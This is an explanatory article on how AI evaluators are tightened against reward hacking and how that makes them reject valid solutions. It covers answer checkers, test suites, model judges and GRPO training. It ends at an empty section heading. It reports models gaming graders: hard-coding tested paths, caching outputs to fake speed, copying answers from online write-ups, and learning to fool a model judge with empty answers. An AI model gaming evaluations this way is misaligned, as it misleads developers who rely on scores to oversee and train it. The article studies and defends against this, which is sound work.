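# How Tightening Evaluators Against Exploits Can Reject Valid Solutions

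## Evaluators, exploits and the two ways to be wrong

An evaluator is a procedure that scores the work of an AI system. It can be a rule that compares an answer with an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a submitted program, a rubric (a list of criteria, each worth points), a language model acting as judge, or some combination. Developers need evaluators because no team of people can read every answer a model produces. They use the scores in benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of tasks, and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts. Sometimes an evaluator gives credit for cheating. When its owners find out, they usually make it stricter, and the stricter version may also reject some correct work.

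### What an evaluator does

The AI developer Anthropic describes the simplest evaluation as one where a model receives a prompt and a grader checks whether the output matches expectations. For a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, the grader scores the finished work with unit tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with the expected behaviour. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 long software tasks graded this way. Each task has 5 to 15 steps. A step earns 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, and an agent solves the task only if it scores 1 on every step.

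In reinforcement learning the score also changes the model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, lay out the usual procedure. The model writes a group of G responses to one problem, and the evaluator gives response i a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

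The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the accepted responses get advantages of about +1 and the rejected ones about −1. Correctness affects the advantage only through the evaluator's verdict, so if one of the rejected responses was correct, training pushes the model away from it as strongly as from the wrong one.

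### Exploits, and why owners tighten

An exploit is a submission that earns credit without doing what the task asks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found one in a public training dataset, where a supposed bug fix contained a special case for the exact path that the test checks, so it passed without fixing the bug in general. Some exploits don't involve the tests. NIST, the US standards institute, found that GPT-5 solved a few security challenges by looking up the answers in online write-ups.

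Holes of this kind are common. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the evaluators for 1,968 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The exact share is uncertain, because a later paper with several of the same authors, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same number of successful attempts but across 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Because the models were told to cheat, both figures measure how many evaluators have holes, not how often models look for them.

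Reinforcement learning can make a model use those holes much more. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) reports a controlled experiment with GRPO. The share of responses that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Someone watching only the pass rate would have thought the training was going well. Exploits already made up 56.2% of accepted responses at the start, and they made up 97.8% by the end.

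Owners tighten an evaluator by changing it to reject exploits it used to accept. According to Zhong and colleagues, they usually do this reactively. After someone finds an exploit, the owners remove the submission, patch that one evaluator and move on. Zeng, Liu and Lin instead attacked their own evaluators during development. In a task about speeding up a cryptography library, one submission stored old outputs and returned them for repeated inputs, and the evaluator measured it as 194 times faster. The reference solution, which comes with the task and counts as correct, was 38 times faster. The evaluator now varies the inputs on every timed call. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another layer, used in training. After a submission passes the tests, a model judge checks it for signs of cheating, and submissions classified as successful hacks get zero reward.

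### Two errors and their rates

A valid solution is a submission that does what the task asks, whether or not the evaluator accepts it. Rejecting a valid solution is a false rejection, which much of the literature calls a false negative. Accepting an exploit or a plainly wrong solution is a false acceptance, or false positive. *CWE-bench* (2026) notes that in security repair, a lenient evaluator rewards incomplete patches and a strict one penalises correct patches that differ from the reference.

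Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

- **False rejection rate:** the valid solutions that the evaluator rejects, divided by all valid solutions.
- **False acceptance rate:** the exploits and wrong solutions that the evaluator accepts, divided by all exploits and wrong solutions.

Computing either rate requires a verdict from outside the evaluator, which is hard to get. Anthropic describes its model Opus 4.5 failing a flight-booking task with a solution that was better for the user. Rajan compared 873 patches that had passed their tests with the reference fixes. In 169 cases, the patch and the reference behaved differently on an input that the task description covers. A language model judged 60 of these patches to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The split is rough, because no person labelled the cases and a second model called 32 more of them wrong. Still, an evaluator's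 owner who treated every departure from the reference as an exploit would have rejected dozens of acceptable fixes.

False rejections are also easier to miss than exploits, because a wrongly rejected solution looks like an ordinary failure by the model, while an exploit contains a trick that is visible once someone finds it. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, lists 28 defects in its own evaluators, of which 24 were false rejections and 2 were false acceptances. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. When every attempt at a task fails, the Beam developers have model judges investigate whether the task was hard or the grading was broken.

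### Why a repair written from exploits rejects too much

Suppose an evaluator's owner collects ten exploits that share a feature and writes a rule that rejects every submission with that feature. The rule catches all ten, but so would a rule that rejects everything, and the ten examples don't show which valid solutions have the same feature. To choose between a narrow rule and a broad one, the owner also needs valid solutions, preferably some that have the feature for legitimate reasons.

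Zhong and colleagues encountered this problem when they automated the repairs. One language model attacked the evaluator and another patched it, so the patches could grow stricter until honest work failed too. They therefore added a solver, a model that attempts the task honestly and must still pass before a patch takes effect. On KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics processors, they saved effort by checking patches against the reference solution instead, which could show only that the evaluator still accepted that one solution. The patches then blocked the standard function for loading custom code, which the task instructions demonstrate. The reference solution never calls that function, so it kept passing and the damage went unnoticed during the repairs.

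*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, reports a milder case. Its evaluator sensibly restores any test data that an agent has modified before the hidden tests run. But six of the benchmark's own reference patches legitimately change test data, so the rule needed exceptions for them. Testing the rule only on cheating submissions would not have revealed this problem.

Tightening an evaluator against exploits tends to make it reject valid solutions, but it doesn't always. The measured loss of valid solutions ranges from no detectable loss in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) to the loss of every honest attempt under the final KernelBench patches of Zhong and colleagues, before they had the offending rules relaxed. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues kept the loss small by validating each repair, partly on a control set of submissions whose correct verdict was already known.

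### A worked example

Suppose an owner tightens an evaluator and runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 submissions, of which 600 are valid, 100 are exploits and 300 are plainly wrong.

| | Submitted | Old evaluator accepts | New evaluator accepts | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid solutions | 600 | 588 | 540 | 48 |
| Exploits | 100 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Plainly wrong | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
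| All | 1,000 | 678 | 545 | 133 |

The pass rate falls from 67.8% to 54.5%, a loss of 133 passes. Of these, 85 are blocked exploits and 48 are valid solutions. The false rejection rate rises from 2% (12 of 600 valid solutions) to 10% (60 of 600). Among the 400 submissions that should fail, the false acceptance rate drops from 22.5% to 1.25%.

The pass rate alone cannot show this split. A new evaluator that accepted 545 valid solutions and no exploits would also have a pass rate of 54.5%, with a false rejection rate of 9.2%. An evaluator that accepted only 455 valid solutions and still accepted all 90 exploits would have the same pass rate, but it would reject 24.2% of valid solutions and catch no more exploits than the old one did.

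The change in the table was probably worth making if the owner cares mostly about whether passing solutions are genuine. The share of passes that were genuine rose from 86.7% to 99.1%. Gupta and Joshi summarize both error rates in a single number, J, which is 1 minus their sum. J also improves, from 0.755 to 0.888. In their account, J is the factor by which errors shrink the training signal. But because J adds the two errors together, it can rise even when five times as many valid solutions fail. The account also assumes that errors depend only on whether a submission is correct, and tightening is likely to break that assumption.

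### Random and systematic rejections

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Given whether a response is correct, a random error doesn't depend on anything else about the response or the problem. A systematic error depends on some other property of the problem or response. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, a string-matching checker whose key is "1/2" rejects "0.5" every time. For their experiments, Egashira and colleagues built evaluators that rejected correct answers if they contained a certain formatting mark or were written in English.

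A 10% false rejection rate can come from random errors or from errors concentrated in one type of solution. If the 60 false rejections in the worked example are random, each valid solution has a one-in-ten chance of being rejected, a second try usually succeeds, and every model loses about the same share of its valid solutions. If instead the 48 newly rejected solutions all use one software library, and no other valid solution uses it, the false rejection rate is 100% for that type of solution and 2.2% for the other 552. Trying again with the same library never helps. A model that prefers the library ranks lower, and training steers a model away from a valid method.

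Random rejections also do harm, especially on long tasks. The tasks in Zeng, Liu and Lin have a median of eight steps. If an evaluator had an independent 2% chance of rejecting valid work at each step, a flawless agent would complete an eight-step task 85% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, it would do so 43% of the time.

Tightening tends to cause systematic errors, because a repair is usually a rule about some feature, and the rule rejects every valid solution that has it. Original tests can also cause systematic errors. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a case in which users complained that a program's help text left out an option. A fix that added the option to the printed text did what they asked but scored zero, because the only deciding test required the function to return the text as a value. This requirement was not added to stop cheating, yet it fails every solution that only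 prints the text.

### Added and inherited strictness

Strictness is inherited if it came with the task and added if owners introduced it to stop exploits. In the worked example, the new evaluator rejects 60 valid solutions. Assuming these include the 12 that the old evaluator rejected, those 12 false rejections are inherited and the other 48 are added. Telling them apart requires comparing the evaluator before and after the change, ideally on the same submissions.

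Much of the evidence about unfair graders concerns tests that were already too strict before anyone tightened them against cheating. Zeng, Liu and Lin cite an annotation effort on SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs, in which reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that may reject valid solutions. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark, are broken, and lists overly strict tests among the causes, along with vague or misleading prompts and tests that check too little. Neither figure measures the effect of anti-cheating repairs. Nor is either a false rejection rate, because both count tasks, and a flagged task's tests might reject one valid approach in fifty or nearly all of them.

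*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) offers a way to check such flags. It loosened one requirement in each suspect test and regraded stored patches that had failed, without running any agent again. Because the patches stayed the same, any changed verdict had to come from the changed test. An evaluator's owner can use the same method in reverse to check whether tightening a test made it reject valid solutions.

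Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, and 61.9% of them failed on the reference solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a more careful effort, SWE-ABS, in which researchers strengthened the tests for 500 tasks and then inspected all of them. In 53 tasks they found new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. The 53 is again a count of tasks, not of the valid patches the tests would have rejected.

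## Stricter answer matching and what its rejections do to training

The simplest evaluators grade questions that have one short answer, most often in mathematics. A rule-based answer checker compares the end of a model's response with an answer key, using rules written in advance. Most of these checkers' strictness dates from their original design, when designers chose narrow rules, partly to keep exploits out. Research on them therefore measures the harm from strict matching overall, not the harm added by one anti-cheating fix. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a study that runs a strict and a looser evaluator on the same answers, or trains the same model with each.

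### From response to verdict

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which an exact-match checker rejected a correct answer. The problem asks for the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure, if each has a one-in-five chance independently of the others. The answer key has 448/15625, and the model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal. A checker works in three steps, and each one can reject a valid solution.

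A checker starts by extracting the final answer. The model is usually told to put that answer in a box, using a command in LaTeX (the markup language for mathematical text). Some checkers read only the box, so a correct answer outside it gets no credit. Others search the text for something that looks like an answer, and the surrounding words can cause errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, an audit of four widely used checkers, Xin (2026) put "The answer is" in front of correct answers. Three of the checkers then accepted 28%, 40% and 49% of them. One of the three also rejected every boxed answer, because it only compares strings and leaves extraction to another program.

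The checker then normalises the answer and the key, rewriting both in a standard form so that differences in typing don't matter. It may delete spaces or treat two LaTeX commands for a fraction as one. A programmer had to anticipate each of these differences. Xin found that two configurations of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's open-source checker, accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

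Units are harder to normalise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that compares the full text and so rejects "180 minutes" when the key is "3 hours". If the checker deletes the units first, it still rejects "180 minutes", because 180 isn't 3, and it also wrongly accepts "3 minutes". The checker has to convert units to get both cases right.

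Finally, the checker tests whether the two normalised answers are equivalent. The strictest test compares characters and rejects the treasure answer, while a test that compares numerical values accepts it. For formulas, some checkers use computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal. Even then, a checker may lack the context it needs. Huang and colleagues show cases of a checker rejecting 45° where the key was π/4, in a question about an angle, and rejecting n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the key was a binomial coefficient with the same value.

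### Which answer forms fail

To find out how often this happens, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in 43 ways. Some rewrites, such as changing 1/3 to 12/36, preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is false and no person or model has to judge it. Accepting any of the other rewrites is an error because they change the meaning. The four checkers returned 307,420 verdicts.

Xin scored each checker only on the answer forms it is meant to handle. This is a fair test of each checker, but the headline range, from 53.8% to 95.2% of equivalent answers accepted, therefore compares results on different sets of answers. The right-hand column below adds the excluded forms back in, using Xin's own counts.

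| Checker | Accepted among forms it claims to handle | Accepted among all 31,266 equivalent variants |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade (exact match, then numerical, then symbolic) | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | about 42% |

The cascade crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent answers and accepted all the others. A training program that gives zero reward in those cases would falsely reject those answers.

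The two Math-Verify rows use the same software and the same answers, but restricting extraction to plain expressions cuts acceptance roughly in half. The two configurations disagree on 49.9% of the variants. Since acceptance falls by only 38 percentage points, the restricted version must also accept about 6% of the variants that the default rejects. It therefore isn't just a stricter version of the default, and switching between them would remove some false rejections and introduce others.

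The losses also differ sharply by answer form:

| Answer form | Variants | Default Math-Verify rejects | Plain-expression Math-Verify rejects | String normaliser rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra whitespace or punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Square roots | 404 | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |
| Unreduced fractions | 2,062 | 0.0% | 100%* | 100%* |

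\* The checker does not claim to handle this form.

The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of answers rewritten from a fraction to a decimal or the reverse, and the plain-expression configuration rejected 19.1%.

Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, because whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the default configuration's failures. That share depends heavily on the mix of test cases, half of which were whitespace and punctuation variants. The default configuration rejected sets at almost the same rate, so in a question bank with many set-valued answers, sets would cause most of the failures instead. Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce these variants in equal proportions, so none of the percentages is a false rejection rate for a real model's answers. The practical advice still holds, because stripping a full stop is much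 easier than writing code to compare sets.

### A tolerance that accepts wrong answers

Checkers that compare numbers need a numerical tolerance, since a model may round. The cascade accepts an answer a for a reference r if

$$|a - r| \le 10^{-4}\,|r|$$

The cascade lets an answer be off by 0.05 when the reference is 500 and by 1 when the reference is 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 for 10,000. Xin tested 1,287 answers that were wrong by exactly one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected all 1,287. The cascade's 16.0% false acceptance rate on this test is therefore the share of answers in the sample whose reference was 10,000 or more.

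Suppose an owner notices this and tightens the tolerance to one part in a million. Off-by-one errors still pass, but only when the reference answer is above 1,000,000 rather than 10,000. The checker also starts rejecting 0.33333 for 1/3, which is off by one part in 100,000 and used to pass. A narrower fix would require exact equality only when the reference answer is a whole number. This would stop off-by-one errors completely and still accept rounded fractions, but it would reject good estimates when a question asks for an approximate value and its reference answer is a whole number.

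### Why designers accept strict rules

Designers tolerate false rejections because most rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues tested three such checkers on four collections of maths problems, and at least 98.8% of the answers each one accepted were valid. A fixed rule is also hard for a model to exploit, because a confident tone or a plausible explanation can't change the result of comparing two numbers.

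All-or-nothing rewards have a similar purpose. Cai and colleagues note that many training systems reduce the reward to 0 or 1 to make exploitation harder. Partial credit would reward features that usually accompany a solution, such as a tidy layout or a reasonable intermediate result, and a model can learn to produce those without solving the problem. An all-or-nothing system rewards only a matching answer, so a valid answer in an unrecognised form gets the same reward as nonsense.

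Training also affects the two errors differently. False acceptances multiply because the model produces more of any exploit the evaluator accepts. When the evaluator rejects valid answers because of their form, the model produces less of that form, so these false rejections can fade, but only if the model has another form available. For example, a model can learn to write fractions instead of decimals, but it can't avoid sets when the answer is a set.

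The usual alternative to strict rules is a model judge, and Cai and colleagues counted the errors of both on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. The rules rejected 52 valid solutions and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 valid solutions and accepted 168 wrong ones. Cai and colleagues divide these counts by all 500 responses, which gives false rejection rates of 10.4% for the rules and 16.2% for the judge, and a false acceptance rate of 33.6% for the judge. These rates are higher if false rejections are divided by the valid responses only and false acceptances by the wrong ones only. At least 168 responses were wrong, so at most 332 were valid, and the judge rejected at least 24% of those. At least 81 were valid, so at most 419 were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those. On this evidence, a small judge working alone makes more of both kinds of error than the rules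 do.

### How many valid answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues had four language models answer questions from the four maths collections and used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses as valid or not. Two people checked 1,000 labels, 200 of them from a fifth collection, and almost always agreed with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues report recall, the share of valid answers that a checker accepts, so the false rejection rate is 1 minus recall.

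| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Huang and colleagues say that rule-based checkers have an average recall of 86%, but of the three they tested, only the VERL checker, which mostly compares strings, has recall that low. The other two can interpret LaTeX and reject about half as many valid answers. All three did much worse on WebInstruct-Verified, which also covers subjects such as physics and finance. Their recall there was 35%, 58% and 47%, so two of the three rejected most valid answers.

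The Hugging Face checker rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Its recall averaged 92% for two models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, and was higher for two weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hardest problems, which only strong models solve and whose answers tend to be complicated expressions that the rules can't match. If so, a fixed checker understates a strong model's lead and rejects more of a model's correct answers as the model improves in training. However, the comparison covers only four models and doesn't follow a single model through training, and the stronger models also write in a different style.

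Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report a much larger number in *TinyV*. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but were rejected by a rule-based checker. Two language models then reviewed these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected responses, a figure people often misread. When people reviewed 200 of the 87,000, they disagreed with the models on only one.

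This figure is the share of rejections that were false, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of model responses that were falsely rejected. The false rejection rate divides the same 87,000 false rejections by all valid responses, including those the checker accepted. If the checker had correctly accepted 700,000 responses, for example, the false rejection rate would be 11%. Only that rate would be comparable with the recall figures above. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in either the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

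### One false rejection in a group of eight

In group-relative training, the effect of a single false rejection is easy to calculate. Suppose a model writes eight responses to one problem, and four are correct. With accurate verdicts, the correct responses get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1, as in any group that is half correct.

Now suppose the evaluator rejects one of the correct responses. Three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The advantages become

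$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

The rejected correct response drops from +1 to −0.77, so training now pushes away from it. The error also strengthens the push toward the three accepted responses (+1.29 instead of +1) and weakens the push away from the four wrong ones (−0.77 instead of −1).

The damage depends on how hard the problem is for the model. The table shows what happens when the evaluator rejects one valid response in groups with different numbers of valid responses.

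| Valid responses among eight | Advantage that response should have | Advantage after the false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 8 | 0 | −2.65 |

On a hard problem with only one correct response, falsely rejecting that response makes all eight rewards zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, although the correct response should have received the largest push in the table. On an easy problem where all eight responses are correct, the model should also learn nothing, but the false rejection makes training push hard against one of them. If the rejected response differs from the other seven only in its format, the model learns to avoid that format.

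Xu and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters on 5,000 difficult questions and compared the rule-based verdicts with those of their two reviewing models. Early in training, the rules rejected every response on 50% of the questions, while the reviewing models rejected every response on only 35%. About 15% of the questions therefore had a correct response that training could not use. This gap later narrowed, but the share of questions that had produced at least one false rejection rose steadily, reaching 47% for one model and 51% for the other by the end. Xu and colleagues take the rise as a sign that false rejections accumulate as the model explores new answer formats, but the share is a running total, so it would also rise if false rejections were becoming rarer.

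### Training with fewer false rejections

Both groups tried to recover valid answers with a hybrid evaluator, in which a model judge checks only the responses that the rules reject. Because this second check can only add acceptances, the hybrid's false rejection rate can't be higher than that of the rules alone, and its false acceptance rate can't be lower.

Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR with the rule-based Hugging Face checker, then repeated the training with a small, general-purpose judge added. The judge raised recall on the training collection from 93.5% to 96.8%. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks was 41.0 before training, 55.0 after training with the rules alone, and 57.3 after training with the hybrid, which took about 26% longer. The strict rules alone therefore gave a gain of 14.0 points, compared with 16.3 for the hybrid.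 These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so a two-point difference deserves some caution, but a hybrid with a different judge also beat the rules on two other collections.

Xu and colleagues built their own judge, TinyV, by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on examples of true and false rejections. It added 6% to the cost of training. They compared training with and without it:

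| Benchmark | General model: rules | General model: with TinyV | Maths model: rules | Maths model: with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the maths model. Xu and colleagues also chose the training questions because they had produced false rejections, so the table shows the effect of the rescue where it is most needed.

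The comparison also mixes two graders, a language model for HardVerify-Math and a rule-based checker for the other three benchmarks. If training with TinyV taught a model to solve more problems but write some of those answers in forms the rules reject, the three rule-graded benchmarks would understate the gain on ordinary questions.

### When training finds the judge's weakness

A hybrid lets the model judge decide every answer the rules reject, including both nonsense and answers in unfamiliar notation. The rules' resistance to exploits therefore no longer protects the reward, because an exploit the rules reject is still rewarded if the judge accepts it.

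Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small judge to recognise more valid answers. On a labelled test of responses that the rules had not accepted, its average recall rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. But when they used the judge to train a model, the rewards it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's assessment of the model's answers fell. The model had learned to submit answers that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted.

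The effect on the final models was large, especially outside mathematics. The last column below shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and the other two show averages over the maths benchmarks.

| Evaluator used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
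| Rules plus a public fine-tuned judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules plus the exploited judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On WebInstruct-Verified, the rules rejected more than half of all valid answers, which slowed learning, but the model still gained five points. When it was trained with the judge instead, it exploited a flaw in the judge, and its best score was slightly below where it had started. This is the best evidence for the designers' preference for strict rules.

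Despite its success, the public judge can be exploited. When Huang and colleagues attacked it with several kinds of worthless answer, one kind fooled it 28.5% of the time. The general-purpose judge was vulnerable too, although training never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover how. Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning did much better. None of the main attack types fooled the two judges of this kind more than 1.1% of the time, and in a training run with one of them, the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Such a judge may let an owner recover valid answers without making the evaluator much easier to exploit, though model judges also have biases even when no one attacks them.

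### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues take a different approach. They leave the evaluator's verdicts alone and adjust how training uses them. Let R\* be the true verdict on a response, 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and let R̃ be the evaluator's verdict. Their model has two constant error rates:

$$P(\tilde R = 1 \mid R^* = 0) = \rho_0 \qquad\qquad P(\tilde R = 0 \mid R^* = 1) = \rho_1$$

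Here ρ₀ is the false acceptance rate and ρ₁ is the false rejection rate, and their sum must be less than 1. The expected verdict is then

$$E[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

In Gupta and Joshi's main simulation, ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2. A valid response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. Errors therefore reduce the difference, which Gupta and Joshi call J, from 1 to 0.7.

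The backward correction reverses this shrinkage by replacing the verdict with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

In the simulation, an accepted response now earns 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A valid response averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0, as they should. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable when they are large because the denominator approaches zero.

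The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for each response by ρ₁ if the evaluator accepted the response and by ρ₁ − 1 if it did not. With ρ₁ at 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A valid response is accepted 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If a wrong response is accepted 10% of the time, its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, then, the updates make wrong responses less likely and do not act directly on valid ones. Valid responses still become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1.

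Cai and colleagues report that both corrections recovered most of the performance lost to simulated errors. However, GRPO, the common training method, undoes them when it standardises rewards within each group. Both corrections shift the original verdict, and the backward one also rescales it, but standardising removes any shift or change of scale. In the group of eight, the backward correction replaces the rewards 1 and 0 with 1.29 and −0.14, and after standardising, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as without the correction.

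An early version of the paper standardised the corrected rewards in this way. A later version explains the cancellation and passes the corrected values to the training algorithm without standardising them within the group. Even without standardisation, constant error rates change only the length of the average uncorrected update, not its direction. Any benefit from the correction must come from other features of real training, such as small batches and limits on the size of each update.

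A developer has to know the false rejection rate to use either correction. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a model judge. Suppose the rules accept 540 of 1,000 responses, and the judge reviews a quarter of the 460 rejections and accepts 15. Scaling up gives 60 false rejections, so the estimated rate is 60/(540 + 60), or 10%. The estimate is only as reliable as the judge. If the judge also accepted 40% of the 100 wrong responses in that sample, which would make it about as lenient as the one in the MATH500 count, it would accept 55 responses and the estimate would rise to 29%.

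### Why constant rates cannot repair a systematic rejection

In the group of eight, one of the four valid responses was rejected, so we can take ρ₁ to be 0.25. Without standardising, the forward correction gives each of the three accepted responses a weight of +0.25 and the rejected valid one a weight of −0.75, which add up to zero. If the rejection was random, no feature separates the accepted valid responses from the rejected ones, so their effects on training cancel over many groups.

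If the evaluator instead rejects that response because it is a decimal, while the other three are fractions, the pushes don't cancel. Fractions always get +0.25 and correct decimals get −0.75, the same weight wrong answers get. Over many groups, the model learns to avoid decimals even though the average rate in the formula is exactly right.

The backward correction has the same limit. Suppose the evaluator never accepts a wrong answer but rejects every valid answer in one form, and that form makes up 10% of valid answers, so the overall false rejection rate is 10%. After correction, valid answers in the other forms get a reward of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, while valid answers in the rejected form get 0, the same as wrong answers. Measuring the rate separately for each form wouldn't help, because the formula would divide by zero for the rejected form. The evaluator gives valid and invalid answers in that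 form the same verdict, so no adjustment of the verdicts can separate them.

Partial rejection is less serious. Suppose the evaluator rejects 5% of valid answers in one format and 45% in another. If the two formats are equally common and the evaluator accepts no wrong answers, the average rejection rate is 25%, and the backward correction gives valid answers an average reward of 0.95/0.75 ≈ 1.27 in the first format and 0.55/0.75 ≈ 0.73 in the second. Training favours the first format, but valid answers in both earn well above the 0 for a wrong answer, so the model can still learn to solve the problem.

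An anti-cheating rule that bans a feature outright rejects every solution that uses it, including valid ones. The evaluator's owner can recover the valid solutions only by changing the rule or by having them judged again by some other method.

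## Added tests that reject correct code

The evaluator for a programming task is usually a suite of tests, and the natural response to an exploit is to add a test that it fails. A submission has to pass every test, so adding one can never lower the false rejection rate. It raises the rate by the share of valid solutions that passed all the old tests but fail the new one. If five new tests each reject a different 2% of valid solutions, all of which passed the old tests, the rate rises by ten percentage points.

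### How a suite grades a patch

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench works. Its tasks come from bugs that open-source developers have already fixed. The model gets the original bug report, called an issue, and the code from before the fix. It submits a patch, and the evaluator runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the unfixed code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second group passes before and after the fix, and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

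The developers wrote these tests to accompany their own fix, so a test can depend on a decision that appears in the fix but not in the issue, sometimes just the name of a function. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request for diagrams that take type hints into account. The developers put part of the work in a new function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports that function by name. A patch that handles type hints correctly but has no function of that name fails on the import, before any test checks its behaviour.

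A test can also check behaviour that is not in the issue description. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the issue describes one missing root in a modular equation. The developers' change fixed that bug and two others, and the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

In other cases the issue leaves a choice open, but the test accepts only one option. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a task about listing the applications installed on a Mac. When the program can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Two agents reported the folder's full name, "Sample.app". The test accepted only "Sample" because the reference patch strips the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

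### What the audits of inherited tests found

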